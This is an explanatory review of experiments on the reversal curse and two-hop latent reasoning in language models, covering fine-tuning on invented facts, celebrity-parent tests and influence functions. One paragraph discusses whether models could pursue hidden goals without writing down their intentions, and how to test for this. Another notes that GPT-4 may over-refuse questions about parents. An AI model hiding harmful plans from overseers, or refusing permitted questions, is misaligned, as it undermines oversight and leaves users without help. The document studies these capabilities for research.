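A model that can reverse a fact in its prompt can also write down the reversed version for later training. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, they gave a model each training sentence separately and asked for rephrasings and inferences. Their instructions included the example "trillips are taller than zax", from which it follows that zax are shorter than trillips. In the second, they put the whole training set in the prompt and asked what followed from one document combined with the rest.

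Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions from near zero to about the level reached when the facts were in the prompt. It also raised accuracy on the nonsense datasets, in many cases above the level reached with the facts in the prompt.

As with reversed pretraining text, the fine-tuned model had now seen the facts in both orders. But a language model, rather than a person, had worked out the missing direction from the training sentences, so those sentences contained enough information to infer it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences doesn't cause the model to make that inference and store the result.

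With the added inferences, the researchers also got better results when each sentence was a separate training example. They suggest that a model learns less from a sentence if the text before it already makes it easy to predict. A document that states a fact and then immediately reverses it would have this problem, because the model can work out the second statement from the first. This complicates the dispute between Max H and Evans over longer passages, since a passage may contain both orders and still be a poor way to teach the reverse one.

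### Newer models and real facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared how 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered open and multiple-choice questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the entity that comes later in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. To distinguish facts a model lacked from facts it had but couldn't access, they first gave each model the text leading up to the later entity and checked whether it could supply that entity.

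For the facts on which GPT-5 passed this check, it could answer 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones without a chain of thought. Twelve of the 13 models did better on direct questions than on reverse ones. When the models chose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. They argue that a model without the two-way association should do poorly on reverse questions in any format. But as the four-candidate example shows, a model with only the forward link can pass when the options are visible. Wikipedia facts also often appear elsewhere in other orders, so some of these models may have learned the reverse direction directly. That could explain why GPT-5's gap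 is 9 percentage points, while the gap for invented name-first facts is about 90.

They also found that a chain of thought narrowed GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. In models trained to reason this way, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not reliably produce, and far fewer of those it had not stored. The researchers take this as evidence that thinking helps a model recall facts it has already stored. For reverse questions, searching through candidates would produce the same pattern, because a search also works only if the model has stored the forward fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the free-diver by such a search.

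### Hidden or missing

Someone who calls the reversal curse an artifact of evaluation may mean that its severity depends on the test, which the evidence clearly supports. The same fine-tuned model can score near zero on an open reversed question and about 70% when it is shown four names, so a model that fails open questions may still be able to use the fact in other reversed tasks.

The phrase can also mean that the model has learned the reversed fact but an open question doesn't reveal it. For invented facts, the evidence is mostly against this. Models give the correct name no extra probability, and they succeed when they can see the candidate answers but fail when the candidates are hidden. For a simplified mathematical model, *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* proves that training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other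 at zero. Even models that pass open reversal tests may store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models that could reverse facts after training with blanks, and found that the internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart.

None of this rules out a test that could reveal a hidden link. The best evidence for one would be a model that learned isolated facts in one order and then favored the correct name over equally familiar names without seeing any of them in the prompt. The clearest case so far of a test missing knowledge that models have is the multiple-choice test, where models scored at chance on description-first facts that they could recall almost perfectly when asked open-ended questions.

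## Fine-tuning on two invented facts that must be combined

The reversal experiments test one fact at a time. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) applied the same method to pairs of facts. They invented the facts, fine-tuned models on them in separate documents, and asked questions that require both. The names Russ, Hay and Showing come from their data.

### 693 couples

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, the person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. Every name is a single token in Llama 3's vocabulary, which is why the people and cities have names like Hay and Showing. Each triplet gives four kinds of question and answer:

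- who Russ's spouse is (Hay)
- where Hay was born (Showing)
- where Russ's spouse was born, with an answer that mentions Hay on the way to Showing
- where Russ's spouse was born, with only the city as the answer

The training data contained all four kinds of example for 450 triplets, but only the two single-hop questions for the other 243. The researchers kept the two-hop questions about those 243 for the test. Training on the 450 complete triplets shows a model what a direct answer looks like and encourages it to learn to combine facts. Each example was written in 30 wordings, so the training set had 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 examples.

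The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o for one pass through this data. At test time, the prompt also included 20 solved examples. For direct questions, the researchers restricted Llama and Qwen to answers from the test set, so these models could not fail by giving the wrong type of answer.

All four models answered the single-hop questions perfectly and did well on two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without the steps, all four were at chance, and Llama scored 0%.

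If the 243 cities are all different, guessing would be right only 0.4% of the time, so an accuracy of 0% is hard to tell from chance. Balesni and colleagues therefore also compared the loss on the correct city (its negative log-probability, so lower is better) with the loss on a random city from the other test answers. For Llama and Qwen, the two were nearly identical throughout training. These models showed no sign of the link from Russ to Showing, just as the GPT-3 models gave the right celebrity no more probability than a random one.

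The evidence on the two OpenAI models is weaker because Balesni and colleagues could not compute this loss for them. GPT-4o also did worse with chain of thought than GPT-4o-mini, and they suspect this is a side effect of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

The single-hop test repeated questions from the training data, so a model could pass it by memorizing the answers. The chain-of-thought scores are better evidence that the models had learned usable facts, because the two-hop questions about the 243 test triplets were new.

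Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama without the chain-of-thought examples, and then without any two-hop examples. Both changes made it much worse at two-hop questions with chain of thought, and its accuracy on direct answers stayed at chance. So the examples of written steps taught the model something it could apply to new couples, but the examples of direct answers did not. A likely reason is that a model can memorize a direct answer as one more fact about Russ. As Balesni and colleagues point out, ordinary training rewards the right city equally whether the model recalled it or reasoned to it.

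### Two attempts to repair the failure

A transformer, the type of network used in all these models, passes its internal state through a stack of layers. To answer directly, it has to retrieve Hay in one layer and use Hay to retrieve Showing in a later one. If training happened to store Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model would retrieve Hay too late to use it to retrieve Showing.

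The order in which the layers store the facts cannot be the whole explanation. If the facts were spread over the layers at random, about half the pairs would be in a usable order, and Balesni and colleagues would have expected accuracy of around 50%. They tested the idea anyway by forcing the order in Llama. They trained only layers 0–12 on the marriages, then only layers 12–24 on the birthplaces, then all layers on the two-hop examples, and repeated the cycle once. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

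They also tried to get the model to retrieve the bridge entity. During training on two-hop questions, they added a penalty that shrank as the internal state at layer 10 of 32 better represented Hay. One version measured how well that state predicted Hay's name when decoded as if it came from the last layer. The other measured how closely it resembled the model's input vector for Hay's name. Neither version improved direct answers.

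The penalty reached zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions. The model had apparently memorized the bridge entity for each training question instead of learning to find it for new ones. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model that has retrieved Hay can then find Showing. Another weakness, according to Balesni and colleagues, is that the penalty gives the model no incentive to use the bridge entity for another lookup.

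### Both facts in one document

The result changed when the two facts appeared in the same training document. One such document contains a question about Russ and the answer that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The researchers always put the facts in that order to avoid the reversal curse. After this training, Llama answered some two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps.

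The model also answered some questions correctly without fine-tuning when the facts were in its prompt, even though they were mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples. As with the reversal curse, success when the facts are in the prompt is not an exception to the two-hop curse.

Same-document training puts the facts in the weights, but the model may not be combining them. Training on a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing makes the model more likely to predict Showing in a text that has already mentioned Russ. The model could learn this link directly, without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for why the same-document setup works.

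Other researchers treat this kind of co-occurrence as contamination. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, excludes any question whose first and last entities might have appeared in the same training text. That rule would exclude every question in the same-document experiment.

Balesni and colleagues made the direct link harder to learn by putting other material between the two facts. Adding details about Russ and Hay, such as their heights and their climbing trips, had little effect on accuracy. Adding three other couples lowered it to about 5%, which is still above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss on the correct city was still lower than on a random city.

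The team presented a revised version of the paper in a 2025 forum post, *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*. A commenter there argued that these results are not much evidence of reasoning. A document about four couples contains four cities, so a model that remembers only which names and cities shared a document could pick one of the four. It would sometimes be right, and its loss would be better than chance. A co-author agreed that success after same-document training probably does not count as true reasoning, and wished they had compared accuracy with a random choice among the names in the document.

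The commenter suggested looking at the wrong answers. With made-up numbers for documents about four couples, the possibilities look like this:

| What the model learned | Correct city | Another city from the document | Any other city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and cities belong together in a document, recalled every time | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| The same, recalled for one question in five | 5% | 15% | 80% |
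| How to combine the two facts, successful for one question in twenty | 5% | 0% | 95% |

The last two rows both have 5% accuracy, so distinguishing them requires looking at the wrong answers. This works only if the same four couples appear together in every wording. If the other couples change each time, Russ always appears with Showing and only occasionally with any other city, so even a simple association would favor the correct answer.

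The commenter later ran the three-couple version with a different random seed, got about 25%, and became much more confident that the model was really reasoning. That score alone does not justify the confidence, because a model that remembered the document perfectly and picked a city at random would score the same. The author replied that results varied a lot between seeds. He said he too thought of the model as having separate mechanisms for memorizing and generalizing, and that training might strengthen either one.

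Two further experiments could separate the explanations. One is to reverse the order of the sentences, so that the document gives Hay's birthplace before it mentions Russ. A left-to-right model then isn't trained to predict Showing from Russ, but it still learns both facts in the direction it needs. If it could answer the two-hop question, it would have to be combining the two facts.

The other test is to change Hay's birthplace after training. The experimenter would fine-tune the model again on a document saying that Hay was born in a city called Active, without mentioning Russ, and then ask where Russ's spouse was born. A model that finds the answer through Hay should now say Active, while one that learned a direct link from Russ to the city should still say Showing. Until someone runs a test like these, the same-document result shows only that a model can give the right answer without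 writing out steps, not that it combines the two facts to get there.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

Inventing only one of the two facts lets a model succeed without giving it this shortcut. Pretraining then cannot have linked the first and last entities, and the fine-tuning data never has to mention them together. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used this design within weeks of the original two-hop paper.

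The experiment randomly paired 20 invented people with 20 real cities and fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open language model, on the pairs. In one dataset, the invented fact is the first hop. The model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then asked what language people speak in the city he is from. In the other dataset, the invented fact is the second hop. The model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and is then asked who is the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple.

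Feng and colleagues ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave them, rather than asking it to write an answer. They counted from 0 for the most probable, so a random order would put the correct answer at 9.5 on average. Before fine-tuning, the averages were 9.25 for questions with an invented first hop and 9.50 for those with an invented second hop, so the model had no useful hints. Fine-tuning lowered them to 0.00 and 1.80, which means the correct language ranked first for every person in the first-hop dataset.

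This test is easier than writing the answer, but passing it is hard to explain unless the model uses the bridge entity, Tokyo, which is the only link between John Doe and Japanese in the training data.

Feng and colleagues also tested where the model has to store a fact to use it in each hop. They froze either the first 24 layers or the last 8 layers of OLMo-7b during fine-tuning, so the model could store the new facts only in the other layers. The table shows mean ranks, where 0 is the best possible.

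| Layers frozen | Invented first hop: the fact itself | Two-hop answer | Invented second hop: the fact itself | Two-hop answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model recalls the fact perfectly whichever layers store it, but it can use the fact as the first hop only if the early layers store it, and as the second hop only if the late layers do. A test of simple recall would not detect this difference. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes a similar division, in which fine-tuned models retrieve a new fact either while processing an entity's name or at the final position before the answer, and sometimes need both.

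These results cast doubt on the attempt by Balesni and colleagues to store facts in the right order. They put the birthplaces, which are the second hop, into layers 12–24 of Llama, which has 32 layers. In OLMo-7b, also with 32 layers, a second-hop fact confined to the first 24 was almost useless for two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues may have had the order right but put the birthplaces in layers that were too early. The two models could differ, so repeating the Llama experiment with the birthplaces in the last eight layers would test this.

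Feng and colleagues' results also depended on the learning rate. At 0.00001, OLMo-7b learned the facts as well as at 0.000003 but was significantly worse at the two-hop questions. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B each needed their own learning rate and showed the same general pattern as OLMo-7b, but more weakly. They also did worse when the invented fact was the second hop.

### How a model might learn to combine facts

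Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to do this in pretraining when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose it has learned where someone lives and is then trained on a sentence about the language spoken in that person's city. It can memorize the new sentence, or it can learn to work out the language from the stored city. The second option gives it a mechanism that also works for facts it learns later. If the consequence comes before the fact, the model has nothing stored to work from and can only memorize.

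They tested this by teaching OLMo-7b a rule that cannot have been in its pretraining data. They assigned an animal to each city and made up two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe dax Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wug the tiger. They trained the model on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, then on only the "dax" sentences for 20 new people, and tested whether it could supply those people's animals.

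The model did much better if the first phase had presented the facts before their consequences, or mixed the two, than if all the consequences had come first. It had learned all the training sentences in every case, so only the order can explain the difference. Even with the consequences first, the model generalized a little, and in some settings of the other three models the order made hardly any difference. Feng and colleagues conclude that another, unidentified mechanism also contributes.

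To check that the model had learned a reusable mechanism, they tried to transplant it. Let W(F) be the weights after training on the facts, W(F, I) the weights after further training on the consequences, and W(F′) the weights of a copy trained on different facts, with the same people assigned to other cities. The transplanted weights are

W(graft) = W(F′) + [W(F, I) − W(F)]

The new model would give the animals of the old cities if the difference in brackets contained only memorized animals, and those of the new cities if it contained a way of getting from a city to its animal. The mean rank of the new animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 in a control that transplanted the effect of training on the consequences alone. The mean rank of the old animals also improved, to 3.30, so the model had partly memorized them as well.

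The animal experiment comes close to combining two invented facts. The people and the animals assigned to the cities are both made up, and no training sentence links a new person to an animal. It differs from the couples experiment in two ways that could matter. Tokyo is a real city that the model had already learned a lot about, and the model learned Tokyo's animal from two-hop sentences about other people, so it had already been trained to use that link as a second hop. In the couples experiment, Hay is invented and appears in only two facts, and no training example uses Hay's birthplace as a second hop.

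The order of training does not seem to explain the failure with couples. When the forum commenter suggested teaching the single facts before the direct two-hop examples, the author replied that he thought they had tried this without success. The commenter tried it too and got the same result.

### Seventeen mixed datasets

The 2025 revision added an experiment based on the mixed design of Feng and colleagues. Its 17 datasets each link about 20 invented people to real things. In one, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on these facts alone, then asked it questions such as who created Nadia's favorite language. The model had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala.

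Averaged over 63 types of question and three random seeds, the results were:

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First hop (Nadia's favorite language) | above 99% |
| Second hop (the creator of Scala) | about 65% |
| Both hops, answered directly | about 20% |

The model can only combine facts it has, so without guessing it could score roughly 65% at best. It scored about a third of that. Results differed widely between types of question.

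The 20% can't be compared directly with the 0% in the couples experiment, because guessing is easier here. The researchers again limited the model to answers from the test set, and a dataset of 20 people has at most 20 answers to a given question. A random choice would be right at least 5% of the time, and more often when several people share an answer. The loss is better evidence, because it was well below the loss on answers shuffled between people, which means the model favored answers that fit the particular person.

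The team says that no shortcut could produce this result. That seems right for programming languages, since nothing about Nadia's name suggests Scala. But another example says she was born in Finland, and her surname, Virtanen, is common there. A model might guess facts about Finland from the name without having learned where she was born. Asking the two-hop questions before fine-tuning would show how much a model can guess from the names. Feng and colleagues did this, and their model scored at chance before fine-tuning, so the case for latent two-hop reasoning does not depend on the 17 datasets alone.

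The team reports that in preliminary experiments, neither the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, nor the use of paraphrases accounted for the contrast between the experiments. The training on the mixed datasets used 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.00000075, compared with one pass at 0.00001 for Llama in the couples experiment. The learning rate had been a plausible explanation because OLMo-7b was sensitive to it.

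### Why a natural fact might help

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failure with two invented facts comes from how the model represents the bridge entity. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains the model to produce Hay as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to respond to Hay as an input. A direct two-hop answer requires the internal state that would produce Hay to also work as the input for the next lookup, but nothing in the training makes it do so. Chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes Hay's name and then reads it.

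A commenter asked why real entities don't have this mismatch. The author replied that the team had no good explanation. He thought the bridge entity might need to appear in many facts, in both roles, or in other two-hop questions.

Another commenter similarly suggested that a model that has seen Hay in only two facts has had no reason to form a single concept of Hay, while it already has one for anything familiar from pretraining. Six months later, this commenter reported an informal experiment with sets of six matching items, such as a country, a color, a number and an animal, with 30 possible directed links between the items in each set. After training on 12 of these links, Pythia 70M, a very small language model, could supply links it had not seen. Gemma 3 1B could not, though it had only a lighter form of fine-tuning. The experiment is unpublished, and it is not a clean test of two-hop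 reasoning because some of the missing links may be reversals of links in the training data. But it suggests that invented links can become easier to combine when each item takes part in several of them.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* offers a more specific explanation. It measured how much two-hop information transformers of different sizes can learn, and found that answering directly seems to require learning each fact twice, while chain of thought does not. One of its researchers added in the forum thread that a model trained on invented data could get from Russ to Showing only if other two-hop questions had used the marriage as a first hop and the birthplace as a second hop. The 243 test triplets in the couples experiment meet neither condition.

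The same researcher noticed that this does not fully explain the mixed result. During pretraining, the model may well have seen Scala's creator used as the second hop of some question, but Nadia's favorite language appeared only as a single fact, and the model could still use it as a first hop. Either the model needs less practice with a first hop than with a second, or it handles invented facts about real things differently from invented facts about invented things.

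The mixed design does not separate these explanations, because it replaces both the second fact and the bridge entity with real ones. A cleaner comparison would keep the real bridge entity and invent both facts. The model would learn that Nadia's favorite language is Scala and, in a separate document, that Scala's mascot is a heron, with no two-hop examples about Scala. If it could then name the mascot of Nadia's favorite language, the familiarity of the bridge entity would be the important factor. If it failed, the problem would more likely be that the second fact was newly learned.

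Knowing a fact from pretraining is not enough either, since Llama failed to use most of the second-hop facts it could recall. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert facts, which a model can recall but not build on. It tested whether a simple linear readout could extract each fact from the model's internal state before fine-tuning, and the result was a better predictor than recall of whether the fact would be active. The inferences in that paper are looser than two-hop questions, so the distinction may not apply here, but it would explain a gap like the one between 65% and 20%.

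### From a curse to lessons

The original version of the paper suggested, based on the couples experiment, that language models lack a general capacity for latent multi-hop reasoning. It defined the two-hop curse as a complete failure to compose separately learned facts without chain of thought. The revision keeps the experiment and its result but drops the term "two-hop curse".

| | November 2024 | 2025 |
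|---|---|---|
| Title | *The Two-Hop Curse* | *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* |
| Two invented facts in separate documents | Chance | Chance (same experiment) |
| One invented and one natural fact | Not tested | About 20% |
| Facts seen together | Models can combine facts only in this case | Models can combine facts in this case |
| Questions about real facts | Nine models, as support for the curse | 19 models, in an appendix, as context |
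| Conclusion | Models may have a fundamental limitation | Models can do latent two-hop reasoning, and results depend heavily on the experimental setup |

The new experiment contradicts the original definition, because the model learned about Nadia and about Scala's creator separately and still combined the two facts. Of the three claims, the setup claim still holds and the impossibility claim is false. The default claim needs qualifying, because models fail by default when both facts are new and learned separately, and are unreliable when one is natural. Newer models do better when both facts are natural. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of such questions without chain of thought.

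The advice on AI safety also changed. The original version suggested that the curse might make models easier to oversee and less able to pursue hidden goals. The revision warns against judging this by two-hop questions, because a model planning something harmful might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, where combining them is easier. It recommends testing directly whether a model can complete harmful tasks without writing down its intentions.

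A forum commenter thought this was an overcorrection. He said that basic experiments like the one on the reversal curse had changed his view of language models more than realistic safety tests had, and that one messy result did not rule out other clean failures. The author agreed that the team might have changed its view too much after expecting something like the reversal curse and not finding it. In another reply, he said that they had not meant to imply that latent two-hop reasoning "just works", and that success probably depends on factors nobody has identified yet.

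## Reversed questions about real people

Max H objected that fine-tuning on short sentences about invented celebrities is weak evidence about pretraining. In the online discussion, Evans replied by citing a test of pretrained models on real celebrities and their parents, and a study that estimated how much a single training text changes a pretrained model's answers.

### Celebrities and their parents

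In Experiment 2 of their paper, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular people on the film database IMDb. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of a celebrity and a parent. When given the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of these pairs. In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4 answers that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

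The 33% comes from a generous scoring rule, which counted a success if any of ten answers was the celebrity. The researchers asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, because a parent may have several children and the question was only "Name a child of" followed by the parent's name. A chart caption in the same paper gives GPT-4 a score of 28%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but GPT-3.5's score in that chart is an average over ten answers, so the 28% is probably GPT-4's average.

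If 28% is GPT-4's average success rate on a single try, asking again hardly helped. A model with a 28% chance of success on every try, for every pair, would name the celebrity at least once in ten tries for 96% of the pairs. GPT-4 did so for only 33%, so it must have named some celebrities on nearly every try and most of the others on none.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and several Llama-1 models on the 1,573 pairs. For Llama-1, they measured the probability of the correct name instead of sampling answers. All these models were much better at naming the parent than the child.

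### Selecting the pairs

The reverse test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction. That kind of selection produces a gap even in a model with no directional weakness. Suppose a model can name the parent for 500 of 1,000 pairs and the child for 500, and the two groups only partly overlap:

| | Names the child | Fails to name the child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the parent | 300 | 200 | 500 |
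| Fails to name the parent | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

This model scores 50% in both directions. But if an experimenter keeps only the 500 pairs for which it named the parent, it scores 100% forward and 60% in reverse, and the experimenter might report a reversal curse of 40 percentage points. Keeping only the pairs for which the model named the child would produce an equally large gap in the opposite direction.

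Berglund and colleagues leave GPT-4 out of their chart because, as they acknowledge, its forward score on the 1,573 pairs is 100% by construction. Comparing 79% with 33% is better but still uneven, because the first figure covers all the parents and the second covers only the selected ones.

Selection may have enlarged the gap, but the published numbers show that it can't have created it. GPT-4 scored 33% on 1,573 pairs, which means it named about 519 children correctly. It was never asked the reverse question for the other 427 parents. If it had failed on all of them, its reverse score on the full 2,000 would be 26%. If it had succeeded on all of them, the score would be 47%, still far below its forward score of 79%.

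This calculation assumes that GPT-4's 1,573 answers were correct. The list of pairs came from GPT-4, so any parent it made up would count as a forward success and lead to a reverse question with no right answer.

GPT-3.5 and Llama-1 provide a partial check, since neither was used to choose the pairs. But both were trained on much of the same public text as GPT-4. If GPT-4 recalls a fact forwards, web pages probably often state it in that order, which would help the other models recall it forwards too.

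### Famous children and obscure parents

Fame is a harder problem, because the model has seen the celebrity's name far more often than the parent's.

Berglund and colleagues' own explanation also involves frequency, since they suspect that the pretraining data contains fewer texts that name the parent before the celebrity. On their account, more text would help with the reverse question only if it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her son. The rival account is that the model has seen too little about her to recognize her name, in which case more text about her in any order should help. GPT-4's scores are compatible with both accounts.

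One argument for the role of order is that people write about an obscure parent mainly because of the famous child. If nearly every text that mentions Mary Lee Pfeiffer also mentions Tom Cruise, then her rare name would be a fairly good clue to her son's identity for a model that linked names in both directions.

Obscurity does seem to matter in its own right, though. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could reliably recall 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without a chain of thought. Reliable recall meant answering in both directions, so word order may also account for part of that difference.

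The celebrity test could separate the two accounts if it included famous parents with obscure children. If fame matters more, models should be better at naming the child from the parent than the parent from the child. If order matters more, the result should depend on which name usually comes first in the training text.

### Refusals, siblings and changed names

Fine-tuning may also have stopped GPT-4 from giving some answers it could otherwise have produced. Developers fine-tune chat models not to reveal information about private individuals, and Berglund and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 might have overgeneralized from this training and avoided questions about celebrities' parents. They tested Llama-1 because its base models have had no such fine-tuning. Those models showed the same kind of gap, so fine-tuning is unlikely to be the main cause.

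The prompt may also have lowered the scores. It told the model to answer "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and used a question about Kathy Pratt's mother as an example of when to do so. A model might take the example as a hint to answer "I don't know" for unfamiliar names. Llama-1 received the same instruction and example, so its results don't rule out this effect. Berglund and colleagues say that performance seems to depend on the prompt and that a small change might raise the scores.

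Siblings are a problem only for the reverse question, which asks for a parent's child. One worked example in the Llama-1 prompt gives Craig Hemsworth as Chris Hemsworth's father, but Liam Hemsworth is also his son. If the celebrity in the pair is Liam and the model answers Chris, the answer is true but doesn't count. GPT-4 had ten tries, so it had a chance to name both brothers. Repeated tries wouldn't help Llama-1, because the researchers measured the probability of one particular name, and the probability is split between the brothers.

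The Tom Cruise example has its own flaw because his mother appears under different names in different texts. A model could reliably link one of her other names to her son and still fail when the question uses the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer. In the online discussion, the authors agreed that the example was poorly chosen and said they hadn't known about the problem when they published. One of them maintained that most of the other examples work.

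That may well be right, but name changes could affect many pairs, and would probably affect mothers more often than fathers. Comparing the reverse scores for mothers and fathers would give a rough estimate of the effect.

The example is still used, though the authors have lost confidence in it. A 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, illustrates the reversal curse with it and lists the forward fact as something GPT-4 was "trained on". GPT-4's training data very probably included the fact in that order, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it also included the reverse. In the survey's version, GPT-4 replies that it doesn't have the information, but an overcautious model would also give that reply.

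A commenter on the original paper found that GPT-4 usually got the right answer if the prompt suggested listing famous people and their mothers. GPT-4 therefore had the forward fact under the very name in the question, and could recognize the match once it had written the fact down. (Mayne's fine-tuning experiment also used Tom Cruise, but it concerned an invented book and has no bearing on his mother.)

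### Estimating the effect of one training text

Evans's other piece of evidence came from Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They asked how a pretrained model's answer would change if its training data contained one more copy of a particular text. Retraining the model for every text would take far too much computation, so they estimated the change with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

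The technique compares two small changes to the weights. One is the change that training on the text would cause. The other is the change that would make the answer more probable. If the two point in similar directions, the text has a high influence on the answer, and if they have nothing to do with each other, its influence is close to zero. For a text z and an answer with log-probability f, the formula is

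influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the text, and ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights to lower the loss. The matrix H describes how steeply the loss on the whole training set rises when the weights move in each direction. Its inverse shrinks changes that would worsen the model's predictions about everything else.

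Grosse and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. They searched part of the real pretraining data for the texts that most influenced whether the models completed "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". These texts consistently mentioned the office before the name, even for the larger models, where their wording varied a good deal.

The researchers then wrote their own test sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. The model had to supply his name after a description of his office. Sentences that put the office first had a high influence on the answer, even when reworded, while those that put the name first had much less.

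The remaining influence did not depend on the office, since it stayed practically the same when the researchers deleted the office from a name-first sentence. The sentence made the model more likely to write "Zorald Pfaff" in general, without linking him to the presidency. This check is a control, like asking about an unrelated novel after teaching a model about a single author. The researchers found the same pattern with an invented substance called gleem and similar results with real entities.

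Order also mattered for translation from English to Mandarin, where the most influential texts mostly had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the languages reduced the influence by at least a factor of ten. In an example they print in full, it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so adding the English after it made very little difference.

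They suggest that a transformer's lower layers represent the words it has already read, while its upper layers predict the next word. If so, learning to produce George Washington's name as an answer would not change how the model represents him when his name appears in the input. Balesni and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for why a model that can produce Hay's name may be unable to use it for the next lookup.

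This evidence bears on pretraining more directly than the other two experiments do. The models are pretrained, the loss is the one used in pretraining, and the researchers could search the training data, which outsiders testing GPT-4 cannot do. The result also doesn't depend on repeating a few thousand short sentences until the model memorizes them.

Grosse and colleagues point out a serious limitation of their method. It estimates the effect of a tiny change near the end of training, and earlier research found that such estimates can poorly match the results of actually retraining a network. A model might learn to generalize across word orders through a larger reorganization during training that the method would miss. The calculation also covers only some of the model's weights. The method therefore provides good evidence that one more text teaches a trained model a fact in one direction,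 but weaker evidence about the combined effect of a whole pretraining run.

### Wikipedia text in a known order

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, combined real facts with training text whose order they knew. Their test, WikiReversal, uses Wikipedia passages labeled with entities and the relations between them. From a passage that mentions Paris and then says it is the capital of France, they made a forward question with the answer France and a backward question with the answer Paris. They kept only common types of relation and questions with a single answer, which avoids the problem with siblings.

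They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the passages and trained some much smaller models on them from scratch. The scores are exact matches:

| Model | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 21% | 5.2% |
| Small left-to-right model | 14% | 4.3% |
| Small model that learns by filling in blanks | 11% | 7.9% |

Mistral's backward score changed little during fine-tuning, so it learned little or nothing in that direction from the passages. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that it could answer some backward questions because its pretraining data stated those facts in the reverse order.

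This result also counts against Max H's suggestion that longer passages would help, at least for fine-tuning. A Wikipedia passage usually refers to its subject more than once, yet the extra context did not raise the backward score. The forward score was also low, at 21%, so the model may have learned too few of the facts for a small improvement to show.

The blank-filling model helps separate the effect of word order from the difficulty of the questions. It learned to predict any part of a passage from any other part, so its training favored neither direction. It still did somewhat worse on the backward questions, which suggests they are harder in themselves. But its backward score was 72% of its forward score, compared with 31% for the small left-to-right model and 25% for Mistral. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the models differ in design as well as training, but they suggest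 training order accounts for most of the gap.

Kitouni and colleagues call the underlying problem a factorization curse. By the rules of probability,

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

so a perfect model of the text would be equally good in both directions. Left-to-right training on texts that put A first teaches the two quantities on the left. Nothing in it makes the model's value for P(A | B) agree with them.

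### Later tests

No one appears to have published a full repeat of the celebrity test, with questions in both directions, on models from 2025 or 2026, though several papers come close.

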